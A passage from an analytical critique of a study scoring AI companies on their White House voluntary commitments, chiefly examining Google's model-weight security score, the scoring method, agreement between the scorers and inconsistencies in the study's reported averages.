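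Under the third commitment, Appel repeated Google DeepMind's 2023 statement about keeping its models on Google's own infrastructure, and cited SAIF. The rest of the entry covered research partnerships, tools for developers and an industry coalition on AI security. Appel did not mention insider threat detection or limits on staff access, although the commitment's heading, which Appel copied above the answer, includes the words "insider threat safeguards".

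This reply would probably not have earned Google either of its missing points. That gives the study some support, because asking Google directly produced no better evidence than the study's own search had. But the reply was a summary of highlights and left out relevant information Google had already published, such as the existence of its insider threat team, so a safeguard's omission from the email is weak evidence that Google lacks it.

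Another objection is that the study's automated search excluded information from before 2023. This cutoff makes sense for a promise to do something new, such as setting up a bug bounty, but less so for insider threat detection, because an established company may have had a programme for years and have no reason to announce it again. The cutoff excluded Google's 2019 post on insider risk from the automated search. The study also included a manual search, which could have found older documents, so the cutoff made such evidence easier to miss but didn't rule it out.

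### What a yes-or-no score hides

Wang and colleagues describe binary indicators as "potentially reductive", but argue that narrow questions leave less to the scorer's judgement and that anyone who wants a finer scale can build one from the evidence they released.

That second defence does not work well for Google. In Cohere's case, the study quotes the rejected sentence, so readers can decide whether it deserves partial credit. The study gives no quotation or source for Google's two zeros, so readers would have to repeat the search to make that decision.

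A scale with partial credit could give half a point for general security measures that plausibly cover a company's weights, and a full point only for measures specific to weights. Google would then have a fair claim to half a point on each of the three indicators, or 50% overall. Scale AI would stay at 0%, because the study found no relevant evidence for it on any of them. On the actual scale, the two companies have the same score for secure storage and for insider threat detection. Partial credit would also help companies such as Cohere, so it might not improve Google's rank.

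A score of 1 can be as uninformative as a score of 0. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who has assessed AI companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google's bug bounty satisfied the wording of the promise but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Wang and colleagues gave Google the full point for extending its bug bounty to generative AI. Similarly, a company could earn the secure-storage point with controls that stop an amateur but not a professional.

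Because there are few indicators for model weights, a single scoring decision can change the percentage a lot. The next table shows Google's percentage for each possible number of points, assuming the rest of the study stayed the same.

| Google's points on model weights | Model weights | All 30 indicators | Average of the eight commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.3% | 68% |
| 1 (actual score) | 33% | 76.7% | 72% |
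| 2 | 67% | 80.0% | 76% |
| 3 | 100% | 83.3% | 81% |

Google would tie with Microsoft overall if it lost its one point for model-weight security, and with OpenAI if it gained the two points it missed. A decision about a single point changes the score for this commitment by 33 percentage points but the total by only 3.3.

Two of the three decisions look doubtful. The study applied the access test more leniently to Google than to Cohere, and it overlooked a document that would support giving Google the point for insider threat detection. Correcting both would leave Google's score at 33%, but its one point would be for insider threat detection.

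The right-hand column shows the average from the foot of the study's table of commitments, which gives every commitment equal weight, however many indicators it has. Google scores 72% on this measure and ranks fourth, behind Microsoft at 74%. Its third place in the study therefore depends on giving equal weight to indicators instead. Google's low score on model-weight security contributes to the drop, because each of that commitment's three indicators counts for more when commitments have equal weight.

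### How far the scorers agreed

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement" and attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguity in the commitments and differences in how much detail companies publish. Both problems affect the scoring of model-weight security.

The study gives only an overall agreement rate, 75.6%, so a reader cannot tell whether the scorers agreed about Google's model-weight security. If they had a 75.6% chance of agreeing on each of the three decisions, independently of the others, the chance that they agreed on all three would be 0.756³, or about 43%, so they would probably have disagreed on at least one.

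Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck. Two people who tossed coins instead of reading documents would still agree about half the time. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Companies earned about half of the points in the study. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, they would agree by chance about 50% of the time, and 75.6% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.51. On a widely used scale, that is "moderate" agreement, and only values above 0.6 are "substantial."

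Correcting for chance agreement matters more for model weights because companies earned only 8 of the 48 available points, or one in six. Two scorers who awarded points at random at that rate would agree on (1/6)² + (5/6)², or 72%, of the decisions. If the study's scorers agreed on 75.6% of the model-weight decisions, kappa would be only 0.12, barely better than chance. The real figure could be much higher, since the study found no evidence at all for several companies, which left the scorers little to disagree about, but it can't be determined from the published agreement rate.

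Even perfect agreement between the scorers would not show that the scores were right. Both worked from the same collection of documents, so they could give the same wrong score if a relevant document was missing or if they misread a company's policy in the same way. For example, the study gave OpenAI a point for including problems with its models in its bug bounty, but Transformer reported in 2024 that the programme excluded them.

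### The conflicting averages

The study's average of 17% for model weights, which makes Google's 33% look good, is less reliable than it seems. Five companies scored a total of 8 points, out of a possible 48 for all 16 companies, or 16.7%. The abstract that Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at 0%.

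The detailed table for Palantir conflicts with this. Wang and colleagues tick all three indicators there because Palantir is "not a frontier model developer to our knowledge". With those points, the total is 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, only ten companies are at 0%, and Palantir has the only perfect score.

The study does not carry the default points through to its other results. Its summary table shows Palantir at 0% for model weights. Palantir's published overall score of 36.7% is 11 points out of 30, but the detailed table has 14 ticks, which would be 46.7%. Palantir's scores may have been revised in only some of the tables.

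Default points have a precedent in the study. Companies whose flagship models do not produce sound or images automatically got the points for watermarking, and the study acknowledges that this helps explain the 92.2% average there. But such points count a promise that does not apply as a promise kept. Leaving Palantir out of the average for model weights would be more informative. The average would then be 8 out of 45, or 17.8%.

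The default was also applied unevenly. Meta and Stability AI both give away the weights of their flagship models, yet both scored 0%. If they had received default points as Palantir did, the average would be 17 out of 48, or 35.4%, and Google would be slightly below average instead of well above it. Giving them default points would probably be too generous, because even a company that releases its models has to guard them until the release. But Google's standing relative to the average depends heavily on how companies for which the pledge has little relevance are scored.

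Wang and colleagues partly blame the White House for this. They argue that it should have tailored the commitments to each company or its role in the industry, citing weight security as an example of a promise that makes little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models.

### Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship

The study scored Google on Gemini 1.0, which was a year old by the cut-off. Google had announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 and released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 that December. The study scored Google's main rivals on much newer models, including OpenAI's o1, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Meta's Llama 3.3, all from the last four months of 2024.

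Wang and colleagues explain why they used flagship models in general, but not why they chose this one for Google. It is also a poor fit for the pledge, which covers models more powerful than the July 2023 frontier. Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 meet that condition more clearly.

Assessing a newer model would probably have made no difference to Google's scores for model weights. Google's evidence on staff access concerns its production systems as a whole, and a programme covering any of a company's models or AI services can meet the criterion for insider threat detection. For secure storage, a newer model could have helped only if Google had described specific protections for its weights before the cut-off. Google tends to describe security for the company as a whole, and did so even when answering the Transparency Index's questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

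Google's overall score is more open to objection than its score on model-weight security. Two of its other zeros, for the range of risks covered in its adversarial testing and for publishing the results, are based on the technical report for the original Gemini models. Reports on later models might have earned those points, each of which would add 3.3 percentage points to the overall score.

The study may also have scored Google too high, because it did not always keep to Gemini. It gave Google a point for listing intended uses in "their model card for Gemini", but the only entry in its reference list that matches the cited source, "Google 2025", is a model card for Gemma. Without that point, Google's overall score would be 73.3%.

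### Assessments based on other evidence

For an article on the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven signatories how they had carried them out. All except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that Heikkilä found progress on adversarial testing, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting of flaws and public reporting. They say their own findings largely agree with hers. But they do not compare findings on weight security, so this agreement does not particularly support Google's score of 33%.

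The Transparency Index covers the theft of model weights. In its answer, Google wrote that it uses SAIF to deal with security risks, including model theft, and that it applies controls to these risks. Most of its examples concerned other dangers, such as prompts that hijack a model and attackers who corrupt its training data. Stanford CRFM awarded Google the point because SAIF describes measures against exfiltration.

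The index also gives developers a sample answer that would earn the point. In it, an imaginary company keeps its weights on encrypted storage with keys managed in hardware, watches for users who try to reconstruct the weights through repeated queries, and audits staff access logs every month. Google's answer was much vaguer than this.

Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the first Transparency Index in 2023, and the study took its method partly from the index. Google's different result in a later edition of the index does not necessarily mean that its security improved. That edition came a year after the study, let Google answer in its own words, and had one indicator on theft, compared with the study's three. It also accepted a general framework as evidence, while the study required controls specific to weights.

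The index also scores disclosure rather than security, so it cannot show that Google's weights are safe. A developer can earn the index's point for theft prevention by disclosing that it has no measures to prevent theft.
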